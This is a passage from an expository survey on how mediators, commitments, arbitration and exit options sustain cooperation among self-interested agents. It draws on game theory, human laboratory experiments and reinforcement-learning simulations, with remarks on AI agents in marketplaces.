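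This equilibrium is fragile as long as delegating is free. An agent that thinks the other might delegate does better by delegating too. In a large population of defectors, a few delegators would earn 1 against defectors and 2 against each other, so they would spread under replicator dynamics from any starting share. The punishers discussed earlier, by contrast, could repel defectors only once punishers were common.

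But if the mediator charges each delegator a fee of 0.2, an agent that delegates against a defector ends with 0.8 instead of 1. Delegating is then worthwhile only if the other agent delegates more than 20% of the time, so delegators would die out if they made up less than 20% of the population.

The mediator can solve this problem by promising payments that it never has to make. Tennenholtz illustrates the idea with two agents choosing between a fast server and a slow one. Either server runs at half speed if both agents choose it. The mediator promises agent 1 a payment of 10 if both choose the fast server, and agent 2 the same payment if both choose the slow one. Agent 1 then does best on the fast server and agent 2 on the slow one, whatever the other does, so the mediator pays nothing.

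In the game with the 0.2 fee, the mediator could promise 0.3 to any agent that delegates alone. An agent that delegated would then get 1.1 against a defector, 3.1 against a cooperator and 1.8 against another delegator, while one that defected would get 1, 3 and 1. Both agents would therefore delegate and neither would collect the 0.3, but they would have to believe that the mediator could and would pay it.

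Madmon and Tennenholtz (2026), in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, apply payments to an earlier decision: which language model each side will use to bargain. They took average bargaining results for pairs drawn from 13 models and calculated which pair two self-interested users would choose. A platform could raise the users' combined payoff by about 30% if it recommended pairs of models and gave out vouchers only when both users followed the recommendation. Unlike the promise to lone delegators, the vouchers cost money, about a tenth of the original combined payoff.

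Limiting both users to Gemini models raised the total by about 11%, but only if the platform also excluded an outdated version. With that version available, there was a second equilibrium that was worse than no restriction. Madmon and Tennenholtz also acknowledge that mediation can raise the total while making one user worse off, and suggest designing the mediator to prevent this.

### What agents have to trust

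The calculation in the table assumes that both agents know the mediator's rule and that the mediator always follows it. If the mediator mistakenly cooperates for a lone delegator 10% of the time, delegating is better than defecting only when the other agent delegates more than 11% of the time. If it makes this mistake half the time, delegating is never better.

Both agents also have to use the same mediator. If they delegate to different mediators that follow the same rule, each mediator has only one client in the game and defects. An agent that delegates must give up control of its move, because if it could still cancel a payment after the mediator had committed the other agent, it could collect 3.

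With more than two agents, the mediator needs a rule for every possible set of delegators. In the ten-agent game of the previous section, it could be bound to contribute all the units if all ten agents delegate and nothing otherwise. But as with the agreement that needed ten signatures, an agent can still free-ride if the other nine can start again, here by going to a mediator that requires fewer delegators.

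Agents might also leave in groups. Tennenholtz reports a general result for symmetric games, in which all agents have the same options and payoffs. If the number of agents is divisible by 1 × 2 × … × k, a mediator can achieve the highest total payoff while ensuring that no group of up to k agents can gain by deviating together. For example, the result covers groups of two when there are ten agents and groups of up to three when there are twelve.

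In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a mediator's clients lose nothing when it defects against an outsider, since defecting is the best reply. In other games, punishing outsiders can hurt the clients. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) gives the example of agents booking restaurants with limited space. A punishing mediator sends all its clients to the restaurant that the outsider chose, which makes the outsider likely to miss dinner, but many of the clients miss it too. A "Pareto mediator" instead tries to improve the outcome for its clients without making any of them worse off.

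Ashlagi and colleagues faced the same problem in auctions for advertising space. A mediator could enter very high bids for its own clients to punish advertisers who bid directly. They considered this unrealistic and looked for mediators under which a client that reports its valuation truthfully can never lose money. Clients may also refuse a mediator that treats them unequally, as happened in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), where a trained mediator sacrificed one agent's payoff.

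### Commitments without a shared mediator

Two agents don't need a mediator if each can commit to a rule that depends on the other's rule. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a divorcing couple whose dispute is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each spouse can hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates with other flexible lawyers and is aggressive towards everyone else. Hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse than the alternatives, for the same reasons that delegating is never worse in the table. The spouses don't have to agree on one mediator, but their lawyers must be able to recognise each other's type.

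Rules that refer to each other can be circular. If two shops each advertise that they will undercut the other by $50, no pair of prices satisfies both. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by making each rule depend on the other rule itself rather than on the move it produces. For example, a flexible lawyer needs to know only whether the other lawyer is flexible.

They prove that for every two-player game with a finite number of moves, there is a set of voluntary commitments under which any average payoffs the game allows can be an equilibrium, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure against an opponent trying to minimize its payoff. In the game above, that minimum is 1. The "folk theorem" for repeated games gives the same range, but here the agents play only once.

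In the proof, each player submits a fallback move, a number between 0 and 1, and a lottery over the game's outcomes. If both submit the same lottery, they add their numbers, and the part of the sum after the decimal point determines the outcome. For example, 0.7 and 0.6 add up to 1.3, which gives 0.3. Neither player can influence the draw as long as the other chooses its number at random. If they submit different lotteries, both play their fallback moves, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means defecting.

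The lottery can be one-sided. Suppose it gives a 50% chance of mutual cooperation and a 50% chance that agent A defects while agent B cooperates. A then averages 2.5 and B averages 1, no more than B would get from mutual defection. This is still an equilibrium, because B can't get more than 1 by submitting anything else. Commitments therefore make cooperation possible but don't determine how the gains are divided. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that players need a lot of coordination to choose among so many equilibria, and suggest that they talk before signing.

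Software may be well suited to such commitments. Kalai and colleagues discuss an earlier model by Tennenholtz in which each player submits a program that can read the other's. Instructions to a language-model agent would be a weaker commitment, because the agent might not follow them exactly. A short program that makes the final move would be easier to check. Later work, including *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) and *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, extends these results to players with private information.

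### Two forms of arbitration

A mediator has to be able to make the agents' moves for them. It can hold the $65 payment for a bicycle, but it can't easily make sure that the bicycle's latch works as described. In such cases, the parties can agree to let an arbitrator decide afterwards.

In conventional arbitration, the arbitrator can choose any award, while in final-offer arbitration they must choose one of the two parties' offers. Say the buyer of the bicycle asks for a $30 refund, the seller offers $10, and the arbitrator thinks $18 would be fair. A conventional arbitrator can award $18, but a final-offer arbitrator who picks the offer closer to $18 awards $10.

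Most parties would prefer to settle if they agreed on what the arbitrator would do. Bazerman and Farber (1987), in *Divergent Expectations as a Cause of Disagreement in Bargaining*, show that when both sides expect the same award, the range of settlements they prefer to arbitration is as wide as their combined arbitration costs. If both expect a $20 refund and arbitration would cost each of them $6, the buyer will accept $14 or more and the seller will pay up to $26. But if the buyer expects an award of $28 and the seller expects $12, the buyer wants at least $22 and the seller will pay at most $18, so they can't settle, even though arbitration will cost them a total of $12.

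Such optimism is common among people. In an experiment that Bazerman and Farber cite, negotiators put the chance that an arbitrator would choose their final offer at 68% on average, although the true average has to be 50%.

### The chilling effect

In the chilling effect, parties concede less because an arbitrator is available. If the arbitrator splits the difference, a seller asking for $30 and a buyer offering $10 will end up at $20. If the seller lowers its demand to $26, the award drops to $18. Each dollar that either side concedes costs it 50 cents if the talks fail, so both have reason to hold out.

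If arbitrators always split the difference between the two offers, both sides would make infinitely extreme offers. Farber argued that real arbitrators instead form their own view of a fair award and give less weight to offers that seem unreasonable. If the two offers together had a fixed weight of 30% in the award, shared equally, a side that conceded one dollar would lose 15 cents.

Final-offer arbitration is supposed to reduce chilling, because an extreme offer is less likely to win. Suppose the arbitrator picks the offer closer to the refund it considers fair, which is equally likely to be anywhere from $10 to $30. In equilibrium, the buyer asks for $30 and the seller offers $10. If the buyer asked for $34 instead, its chance of winning would fall from 50% to 40%, and its expected refund from $20 to $19.60.

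The offers are still far apart. If the fair refund were known to be between $15 and $25, the offers would move to $25 and $15. Farber's *An Analysis of Final-Offer Arbitration* finds more generally that offers diverge as the parties become less certain about the arbitrator's preferences. *The Chilling Effect Of Optimism* finds that they diverge further when the parties are optimistic, so final-offer arbitration can have a chilling effect too.

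Evidence from wage disputes supports part of the theory. In 1996, New Jersey switched its default for disputes with police and fire unions from final-offer to conventional arbitration. Kong, Silveira and Tang estimated in *Risk and Information in Dispute Resolution* that the gap between the two sides' offers under conventional arbitration was more than twice as wide as it would have been in the same cases under final-offer arbitration. The offers also gave the arbitrator less precise information. But conventional awards came closer to the wage increase that state law called for, because arbitrators weren't limited to the two offers.

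Kong and colleagues' comparison covers offers in cases that went to arbitration, so it does not measure how often parties settle. Bazerman and Farber report that parties settled much more often under final-offer arbitration, even though they calculated that conventional arbitration gave the parties a wider range of acceptable settlements. Optimism alone therefore can't explain why parties fail to agree. In the laboratory bargaining reported in *The Impact of Compulsory Arbitration on Bargaining Behavior* (Kritikos, 2005), the dispute rate rose from about 10% without arbitration to a third with conventional arbitration. For public-sector bargaining, however, *Interest Arbitration Impasse Rates* (Ricketson, 2013) finds only limited empirical support for the strong chilling effect that theory predicts.

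### The narcotic effect

The narcotic effect is the tendency of parties to rely on arbitration after using it. The Economic Council of Canada (1979) treated it as a separate problem from chilling. Unlike chilling, which can occur in a single negotiation, the narcotic effect requires that using an arbitrator once makes the parties more likely to do so again. Repeated use is weak evidence for it, because two parties may keep going to arbitration only because their disputes are always difficult.

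Bazerman and Farber's account suggests one way parties could come to rely on arbitration. Parties avoid arbitration largely because its outcome is uncertain, and cautious ones will concede something to avoid a bad award. If experience makes an arbitrator more predictable, they have less reason to settle.

Predictability could also help agents settle, particularly with automated arbitrators. If both agents could run their case through a copy of the arbitrator beforehand, they would expect the same award, and any fee for the real hearing would give them a reason to settle. But if the arbitrator took their offers into account, they could also use the copy to find out which exaggerated demands worked best.

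### Who pays and who can refuse

If a buyer has to pay $6 to bring a case, the seller can safely cheat it out of any smaller amount. A buyer that brings such a case anyway may protect later buyers by putting the cheating on record, but it alone pays the fee, and the other buyers free-ride on it, just as cooperators who don't punish free-ride on punishers. Making the loser pay the fee would solve this in clear cases.

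The marketplace could instead pay for arbitration from a levy on all trades. Buyers could then pursue small claims, but the parties would have little reason to settle. In the example with an expected award of $20, the settlement range of $14 to $26 existed only because each side would have paid $6 for arbitration. If arbitration is free to both sides, the range shrinks to $20, and the case goes to arbitration if either side is even slightly optimistic about the award. Agents that settle their own disputes would also help pay, through the levy, for the arbitration of those that don't.

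When subscribing to an arbitration service is optional, buyers who don't subscribe may still benefit from it. Suppose a seller can gain $20 by misdescribing a bicycle, but has to return the $20 and pay a $10 penalty if the buyer is a subscriber. If sellers can't tell who subscribes, cheating loses them money on average once more than two thirds of buyers subscribe. The remaining buyers are then protected without paying for the service. If sellers can see who subscribes, they can cheat only the buyers who don't, so the service protects only its subscribers.

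A right to refuse matters most after a dispute has arisen. A seller that already has the buyer's money and expects arbitration to make it refund $20 and pay $6 in costs saves $26 by refusing. Both parties therefore have to commit to arbitration before the trade, or someone else has to hold the payment until the dispute is over. By contrast, an agent that refuses a mediator gets a payoff of 1 instead of 2.

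If only the seller can refuse arbitration, it can accept the cases it expects to win and refuse the rest. This protects it against false claims but lets it avoid arbitration when the buyer's claim is valid. A buyer that learns of this before paying can decline the deal, so honest sellers would have reason to accept arbitration to attract such buyers. But a buyer with no other seller may have to trade on these terms anyway.

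## Laboratory experiments with people

In an experiment, an option to stay out can raise the rate of cooperation and still leave people earning less overall. Suppose players cooperate 80% of the time, but only one pair in ten agrees to play. Cooperation among participants, which counts only those who play, is then high, but most people miss the gains from cooperating. Total welfare counts everyone's earnings, including those of people who abstain or leave.

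### Refusing particular partners

Orbell, Dawes and Schwartz-Shea (1994), in *Trust, Social Categories, and Individuals*, compared Prisoner's Dilemmas with and without the option to refuse to play. Each version had 108 players, mostly students, in groups of six who sat facing each other and did not discuss their choices. Each person made one decision about each of the other five. Everyone had first earned $20 by filling in a questionnaire, and could double that money or lose it all. In the optional version, if either person declined a game, neither gained or lost anything, so L was 0.

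When people had to play, they cooperated in about 45% of games. When they could refuse, they agreed to play about two thirds of the time and cooperated in about 55% of those games. As a share of all games offered, cooperation therefore fell from about 45% to about 36%.

Even if people behave the same way in every game, the right to refuse can raise total welfare in one and lower it in another, depending on how much they lose when cooperation fails. In the harshest of the five games, mutual cooperation paid $2 each and mutual defection cost $5 each, while a lone defector gained $5 and the cooperator lost $7. In the mildest, mutual cooperation also paid $2 each, but mutual defection cost only $1 each, a lone defector gained $3 and the cooperator lost $2. If the average rates applied to both games and each person chose independently, the average person in the harsh game would lose $1.60 when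 forced to play and about $0.40 with the right to refuse. In the mild game, they would gain $0.35 when forced to play and only $0.28 with the right to refuse.

In the 1993 experiment by Orbell and Dawes, letting people decline to play raised total welfare and helped intending cooperators gain relative to intending defectors. Participants showed no ability to recognise defectors, so the intending cooperators' gain came from their greater willingness to play.

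Participants in the 1994 experiments expected women in general to cooperate considerably more than men. But they were not significantly more willing to play with the women in their own group, and the women did not cooperate significantly more than the men.

People who choose their partners may do worse than chance at picking cooperators. Myagkov and Orbell's *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* reports experiments in which students sat in two sets of seven, in full view of each other. They first played five games with unknown partners, which measured how often each student cooperated. Then they took turns choosing partners from the other set. Students who had never cooperated went unchosen 7% of the time in the first experiment and 8% in the second, compared with 23% and 21% for the most cooperative students. When students had to bid for partners, they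 also tended to bid more for defectors.

Myagkov and Orbell conclude that defectors were better at seeming trustworthy than the others were at recognizing them as defectors. However, only 13 of 132 students in the first experiment and 14 of 102 in the second belonged to the most cooperative category, so the comparison is based on few people. It also depends on appearance and manner, which agents that exchange only text don't have.

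### Testing the cycle

In Hauert's model, defectors displace cooperators, loners displace defectors, and cooperators displace loners. Semmann, Krambeck and Milinski (2003), in *Volunteering leads to rock-paper-scissors dynamics in a public goods game*, looked for this cycle among 280 first-semester biology students in 20 groups of 14. Each group played 57 rounds. In each round, a computer picked six students, who could each take €1.25 or join a public goods game. Those who joined then decided whether to contribute €1.25, without knowing how many others had joined. The experimenters multiplied the contributions by 3.6 and divided the result among everyone who had joined.

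For the first seven rounds, the screen showed invented choices to make students believe that most of the others were contributing, defecting or abstaining. In round eight, as predicted, students most often abstained after apparent defection, contributed after apparent abstention, and defected after apparent contribution. The screen showed real choices for the remaining rounds, and the most common choice changed in the predicted order significantly more often than in the opposite order.

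In the last 30 rounds, the average shares across groups were steady at about 32% abstaining, 30% contributing and 38% defecting. The model had predicted at least 42% abstaining. Contributors earned €1.32 a round, defectors €1.46 and abstainers €1.25. With these shares, the average student earned about €1.35, while full cooperation would have paid €3.25. The students therefore gained only about 5% of what full cooperation would have added over everyone abstaining, which is close to the model's prediction that the average payoff would be L.

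The experiment had no version with compulsory participation for comparison, but cooperation in public goods experiments usually drops almost to zero. If it had dropped that far here, average earnings would also have been close to zero, so the option to abstain probably raised total welfare a great deal while leaving most of the potential gain unrealized.

This result depends little on specifically human motives. A student who sees mostly abstainers can expect a small group, and in a group of three each euro contributed returns €1.20 to the contributor. An agent interested only in its own payoff could make the same calculation. But the experiment doesn't show that people learn by imitation, as the agents in the model do, because the students may have chosen their moves by reasoning about what they saw on the screen.

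### Screening on entry and the threat to withdraw

An option to stay out could help cooperation because cooperators are more willing to enter, or because free-riders fear that their partner will withdraw. Nosenzo and Tufano (2015), in *Entry or Exit?*, separated the two effects with a game that each pair of students played once. Each person had 20 tokens. A token was worth 3 points to its owner if kept, or 2 points to each of the pair if contributed. Contributing a token lowered the giver's earnings by 1 point and raised the partner's by 2. Both got 60 points if neither contributed and 80 if both contributed everything.

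Some pairs had to play. In two other versions, either person could decline before playing, and both then received a fixed payoff, which was 61 in one version and 70 in the other. In the last version, each person contributed, saw what the other had given, and could then withdraw. If either withdrew, the contributions did not count and both received 61. The compulsory version and the version with withdrawal had 68 people each, and the two versions in which people could decline before playing had 92 and 154.

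| | Average contribution | Points per person in pairs that played | Points per person, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory | 22% | 64.5 | 64.5 |
| Decline before play, L = 61 | 22% | 64.3 | 63.5 |
| Decline before play, L = 70 | 22% | 64.3 | 68.3 |
| Withdraw after seeing contributions, L = 61 | 47% | 76.4 | 64.6 |

The right to withdraw more than doubled contributions, while the right to decline beforehand had no effect. The later journal version, *The effect of voluntary participation on cooperation*, reaches the same conclusion. But the right to withdraw did not make people significantly better off overall. At least one person withdrew in 76% of pairs, and the figure of 76.4 points comes from only 16 people. If all the original contributions had counted, the average across everyone would have been about 69.4 points, so withdrawals eliminated about half of the gain from contributing.

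Entry with L at 70 appeared to produce a better total, 68.3 (calculated from the number of pairs that played), but only because abstaining paid so well. If everyone had abstained, the average would have been 70.

The option to stay out did not select for cooperators, even though cooperators were more optimistic about others. In a separate game beforehand, people who cooperated expected 48% of the others to cooperate, while those who defected expected only 31%. But Nosenzo and Tufano found no significant link between the decision to enter and either a person's type or their optimism. Only willingness to take risks predicted entry. When people earned 61 points (L) for staying out, someone who intended to contribute nothing risked only one point by playing, so free-riders had little reason to stay out. Raising L to 70 cut the share who agreed to play from 86% to 50%, yet those who entered still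 contributed no more than people who had to play.

Orbell and Dawes found a benefit from entry, but Nosenzo and Tufano say the designs differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell why the results conflict. They suggest that other ways of sorting people may work better. They cite an experiment by Aimone and colleagues in which people could join groups by giving up some of their private returns. Cooperators were more willing to do this, so they ended up together and contributed more.

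The threat to withdraw worked largely because people did not act purely in their own interest. A person who has contributed all 20 tokens gets 62 points if the partner contributes 11, but only 61 by withdrawing. A partner who knows this can contribute 11 instead of 20 and get 89 points instead of 80. The first person would anticipate this and contribute less too, and the partner could then undercut them again. Nosenzo and Tufano calculate that purely self-interested people would contribute at most 2 tokens each in equilibrium, but the students contributed more than 9 on average.

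Participants who contributed less than their partner took a risk, because partners resented it. Those who had contributed more than their partner withdrew in 80% of cases, although withdrawing was in their self-interest only if the partner had contributed about half as much or less. An AI agent that only maximises its payoff would accept a smaller gap than that, so its threat to withdraw would be weaker. Its operator could restore the threat by publishing a rule that the agent withdraws whenever the other side contributes less, provided the other side believed the agent would follow it.

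This kind of withdrawal is also more powerful than ordinary leaving because it takes back what the free-rider has gained. Ordinary leaving lets the free-rider keep the gain and affects only future rounds, so it makes no difference when a pair meets only once. A marketplace could offer something similar to this withdrawal by holding both sides' contributions until each has approved the other's.

Spite can also limit free-riding. Nosenzo and Tufano describe experiments by Cason, Saijo and colleagues in which people who opted out still benefited from the public good. Some who opted in contributed less than was best for themselves in order to hurt those who had opted out. As the rounds went on, people free-rode less than theory predicted. The theory assumes that those who opt in contribute whatever is best for themselves, as agents without spite presumably would.

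### Leaving and choosing partners

The experiments in *Do Cooperators Exit More Readily than Defectors?* contradicted the prediction that cooperators leave first, and gave some evidence that defectors were more prone to leave. Cooperators expected more cooperation from their group than defectors did, but the data did not support this as the reason they stayed. Cooperators often stayed even when leaving would have paid them more, apparently for the same ethical or group-minded reasons that had led them to cooperate.

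This matters for agents whose operators want them to cooperate but also to find the best available payoff. Such an agent might contribute while in a group but leave as soon as another offer pays more. Contributors could then leave first, as originally predicted, even though the prediction failed for people.

How easily a partner can refuse also affects cooperation. In *Choice of Partners in Multiple Two-Person Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hauk and Nagel, 2001), participants played several games at once, each with a different partner and a fixed number of rounds, and could opt out for a fixed payoff. Under mutual choice, a game took place only if both people agreed to it, while under unilateral choice one person's agreement was enough. Unilateral choice led to less defection and fewer exits. Participants who intended to defect were more likely to try to leave than those who intended to cooperate.

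Gaudeul, Crosetto and Riener (2017) found that high barriers to exit raised total welfare in joint projects by keeping pairs together. The projects had uncertain results, and partners could not fully observe each other's behaviour. When leaving was easy, people left too often, partly because they overestimated the chance that their partner would leave and did not want to be left alone in the project. An AI agent may not mind being left alone, but it could also overestimate the chance that its partner will leave. If both agents expect the other to leave, each has a reason to leave first.

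The value of the outside option also affects cooperation. *At-will Relationships*, by Wilson and Wu, describes an experiment in which pairs played open-ended Prisoner's Dilemmas and either partner could permanently end the relationship and take a fixed payoff. According to Nosenzo and Tufano, this option could substantially increase cooperation.

A high outside payoff could weaken this effect, as the earlier example of a partnership with a 90% chance of continuing shows. A defector gains 2 at once. If its partner then leaves, each gets L instead of 3 in the later rounds, so a higher L reduces the loss equally for both. The partnership would have lasted nine more rounds on average, so the defector loses 13.5 if L is 1.5. If L is 2.8, it loses only 1.8, which is less than the 2 it gained, so it is better off defecting.

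A high payoff for abstaining from a group game, by contrast, may help cooperation. Boun My and Chalvignac, in *Voluntary participation and cooperation in a collective-good game*, found that an attractive outside payoff raised contributions and slowed their usual decline over repeated rounds. Nosenzo and Tufano describe the positive effect as weak. The payoff gives people a reason to avoid groups with many free-riders, as in Hauert's model, and those who stay can keep contributing.

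Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011), in *Dynamic social networks promote cooperation in experiments with humans*, studied exit options in larger networks with 785 people recruited online. In each round, a person could pay 50 units per neighbour to give each neighbour 100, or give nothing. People had to make the same choice for all their neighbours, so they couldn't retaliate against one defector without also hurting the cooperators they were linked to.

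In some networks the links stayed fixed, and in others the experimenters reshuffled them at random. In the rest, people could break or form links themselves, with either 10% or 30% of all pairs coming up for a decision after each round. Cooperation declined over time in every version except the 30% one, where it stayed high as people tended to drop defectors and connect with cooperators.

A cooperator saves 50 units a round by breaking a link with a defector, so a self-interested agent would do it even without anger or a sense of fairness. But when a cooperator gives 100 units to a defector at a cost of 50, the pair's total earnings rise by 50, and breaking the link loses that gain. Total welfare therefore improves only if the threat of losing links keeps enough people cooperating to make up for the gains lost from broken links. The result for 10% of pairs suggests that a right to leave has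 little effect if people can rarely use it.

### Moving to a group with sanctions

People can also leave one set of rules for another. In *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions*, Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006) had 84 people play a public goods game for 30 rounds, an experiment that researchers have since repeated with language models. At the start of every round, each person chose to join a group with sanctions or one without. After seeing the contributions, members of the group with sanctions could pay to fine or reward each other. A fine cost the punisher 1 unit and the target 3. Everyone could see what people in both groups had contributed and earned.

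Only about a third of the participants chose the group with sanctions at first. In the other group, contributions fell towards zero. By the end, more than 90% of people had moved to the group with sanctions, and they contributed almost everything they had. Many people contributed more as soon as they moved, so the group did not grow only by attracting people who already cooperated.

At first, people in the group with sanctions earned less than those in the group without them because of the fines. Later, when contributions were high and members rarely needed to punish, they earned more than the other group. If the experiment had stopped after a few rounds, the results could have shown that sanctions raised cooperation but lowered earnings. Everyone had to belong to one of the two groups, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have joined either if they could have stayed out of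 both.

The migration depended on some members paying to punish free-riders when they had little to gain from doing so. If self-interested agents all left the fining to each other, free-riders could safely join the group with sanctions, and that group would offer contributors no advantage. A platform could solve this by fining free-riders itself and charging members to cover the work, as in the model of an institution that collects an entrance fee.

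In *Exit, Punishment and Rewards in Commons Dilemmas*, Bravo and Squazzoni (2013) found that punishment on its own raised cooperation in a public goods experiment more than rewards did, but rewards had the stronger effect when people could also exit. They suggest that combining exit with rewards leads people to expect more from cooperation and better behaviour from others. This explanation concerns how people perceive the situation, so it may not apply to agents that calculate only the payoffs.

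### Disputes with and without an arbitrator

Field data on arbitration cannot easily separate the effect of the procedure from the effect of the cases that reach it. In *An Experimental Comparison of Dispute Rates in Alternative Arbitration Systems*, Ashenfelter, Currie and colleagues (1992) avoided this problem by having pairs bargain over money under several procedures. The arbitrator's idea of a fair award came from the same range of values in each procedure, so differences in its predictability could not explain differences in dispute rates.

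More pairs reached agreement when a dispute cost more. Disputes were least common without arbitration, when pairs that failed to agree lost the whole amount. Final-offer arbitration produced at least as many disputes as conventional arbitration. This result contradicts the hope that final offers bring the parties together and differs from the higher settlement rates that Bazerman and Farber reported.

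But a lower dispute rate does not necessarily mean higher total welfare. Kritikos reported dispute rates of about 10% without arbitration and a third with it. If a dispute without arbitration destroys the whole gain from a deal, bargainers lose 10% of the possible gains on average. With arbitration, they lose an average of a third of the cost of a hearing. Arbitration would then leave them better off as long as a hearing cost less than 30% of the gain from the deal, despite the higher dispute rate.

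Ashenfelter and colleagues also found that disputes became less common when awards in conventional arbitration were harder to predict. An AI agent that cares only about its average payoff would not settle just to avoid that uncertainty, so a marketplace of such agents would have to rely more on the fee for a hearing to encourage settlement.

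## Simulations with reinforcement-learning agents

A reinforcement-learning agent tries out moves, tracks the reward that follows each one, and gradually chooses the moves with higher rewards more often. In a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting brings a higher reward whatever the partner does, so agents that each learn from their own rewards tend to end up defecting. These agents don't need to see other agents' rewards, unlike the imitators in Hauert's model.

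### Learning whom to play with

*Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019) tested whether reinforcement-learning agents would learn to cooperate if they could choose their partners. Twenty agents played for payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. In every round, each agent saw the others' last moves and picked a partner. The chosen agent could not refuse, and any number of agents could pick the same one. When playing, an agent knew only its partner's last move, which left four possible strategies: always cooperate, always defect, Tit for Tat and its reverse.

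At first the agents picked partners almost at random and learned to defect. After about 2,500 episodes, they more often picked partners that had just cooperated, and exploited them. From about 5,000 episodes, agents began to retaliate, and Tit for Tat spread. Mutual cooperation became the most common outcome at around 10,000 episodes, when 90% of the chosen partners had cooperated in their previous game. After 15,000 episodes, a clear majority of games ended in mutual cooperation. When the experimenters paired agents at random, the agents quickly learned to defect and never learned to cooperate.

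Cooperators benefit because being chosen brings them extra games. A defector that nobody picks plays only the game it starts itself and earns at most 4. A cooperator that picks a cooperator and is picked by one earns 3 from each game, for a total of 6. Being picked by a defector does no harm, since the lowest payoff is 0. Being chosen would be less of an advantage in a marketplace where a bad deal can lose money.

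Tit for Tat agents restrained defectors by punishing them. But after an agent punished a defector, others saw that its last move was a defection and were less likely to pick it in the next round. Agents that always cooperated avoided this penalty and tended to earn the most, much like the cooperators in earlier models that left punishment to others.

The outcome also depended on how often agents tried random moves. Agents that did so too rarely failed to reach cooperation even in twice as many episodes, while those that did so more often went through the phases faster but cooperated less in the end.

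A follow-up by Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026), *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, varied what 32 agents knew about each other. Agents saw a potential partner's last 1, 5 or 10 moves, and in some versions also its identity. Without identities, longer records delayed cooperation but didn't significantly change its final level. A defector that sees only one move can't tell an unconditional cooperator from a Tit for Tat agent that has just cooperated. With a longer record, it can tell them apart, and it picks the unconditional cooperator, which won't retaliate.

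Showing agents each other's identities reduced cooperation when they could see only one past move. Fewer than 30% of those games ended in mutual cooperation. When agents saw identities and 5 or 10 past moves, more than half did, which was not significantly different from the versions without identities. Son and colleagues explain that a defector has to learn only how to treat the agent it picks, while a popular cooperator has to learn separately for each of its many visitors whether to retaliate. A marketplace that gave agents permanent names but no usable records might therefore help defectors more than cooperators.

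### Learning when to leave

The agents in these simulations could pick partners but couldn't turn anyone down. Leung and Turrini (2024), in *Learning Partner Selection Rules that Sustain Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, instead only let agents leave a partner. Twenty agents played 20 rounds per episode with Axelrod's payoffs (5, 3, 1 and 0). Before each round, either partner could end the pairing, and both then got a random new partner from the free agents.

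These agents also began by learning to defect, but cooperation eventually prevailed. Agents learned Tit for Tat and the rule of leaving defectors and staying with cooperators, which earlier models had built in. Some learned instead to stay with a partner that had defected, even when this lowered their own reward.

Agents in this simulation could see a new partner's last move, so if an agent defected and then left, its next partner would know. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *Defection at First Sight*, removed that information. Cooperation still emerged, but it stabilised only after about a million episodes. Most agents learned by trial and error to defect in the first round with a new partner, stay with that partner, and cooperate afterwards. This is the kind of waiting period that Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara derived mathematically.

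With these payoffs, one round of waiting is too short to deter hit-and-run defection by itself, so Tit for Tat may have provided the rest of the deterrent. Some agents used it from the second round on and answered a first-round defection with another defection. An agent that kept changing partners would keep meeting this response instead of earning a payoff of 5.

The same team worked out mathematically when leaving helps. In *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026), each agent has a probability of cooperating that it adjusts as it learns. It can't react to its partner's last move within the game, so any response has to come through staying or leaving. Cooperating costs an agent c and gives its partner b. If agents always stay or always switch, the model predicts that the population ends in defection. If they leave defectors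 and stay with cooperators, and each episode lasts two rounds, average learning moves the population towards cooperation when

b × variance > 2c

The variance measures how much agents differ in their probability of cooperating. With b = 3 and c = 0.1, it must exceed about 0.067. If half the population cooperates 80% of the time and the other half 20%, the variance is 0.09, which is high enough. If the halves cooperate 70% and 30% of the time, it is 0.04, which is too low, although average cooperation is still 50%. If all agents were alike, there would be no benefit in keeping a cooperative partner, because a new one would be just as good. Longer episodes make the condition easier to meet.

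Learning can also create the differences among agents that cooperation depends on. When every agent started out cooperating half the time, a low learning rate kept the agents too similar for cooperation to develop. At a higher rate, chance experiences made their behavior diverge, and a group of cooperators formed. If most agents in a marketplace ran on the same language model, they might not differ enough, and a right to leave would then do little to separate cooperators from defectors.

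### Whether cutting links causes cooperation

When simulated agents learn both how to play and whom to play with, it is hard to tell which kind of learning drives the other. Ueshima, Omidshafiei and Shirado (2023), in *Deconstructing Cooperation and Ostracism via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, separated the two by fixing part of one agent's behaviour in a two-agent game. Each agent got 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 2 and the cooperator lost 1. Either agent could cut the link between them, which left both with 0, and they could restore it if both agreed. Each episode had ten steps, and the agents trained for 200,000 episodes.

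| Fixed behaviour of one agent | Without link-cutting | With a chance to cut at every step |
|---|---|---|
| None | No lasting cooperation | No lasting cooperation |
| Always cooperates | Cooperation collapses | Cooperation falls, then recovers |
| Plays Tit for Tat | Cooperation in most runs | Cooperation in most runs, and sooner |
| Cuts links with defectors | No lasting cooperation | No lasting cooperation |

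The last row shows that ostracism (here, cutting links with defectors) did not produce cooperation by itself. The agent with this fixed rule could still defect, and it learned to. Its partner then had no reason to cooperate, because cooperating with a defector lowered its payoff by 1, while losing the link did not lower it.

An agent that always cooperated had a reason to cut links, since it lost 1 per step when exploited and nothing when disconnected. It learned to seek a connection 63% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 40% after a defection. This imperfect ostracism was enough for cooperation to recover. When the agents could cut links only every second step, cooperation collapsed.

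Ueshima and colleagues then turned off learning about links, so that agents connected and disconnected at random. Almost no cooperation developed, even when one agent always cooperated or played Tit for Tat. The option to cut links therefore helped only when agents learned to use it selectively. In this game, the presence of a cooperator led to ostracism, which protected cooperation.

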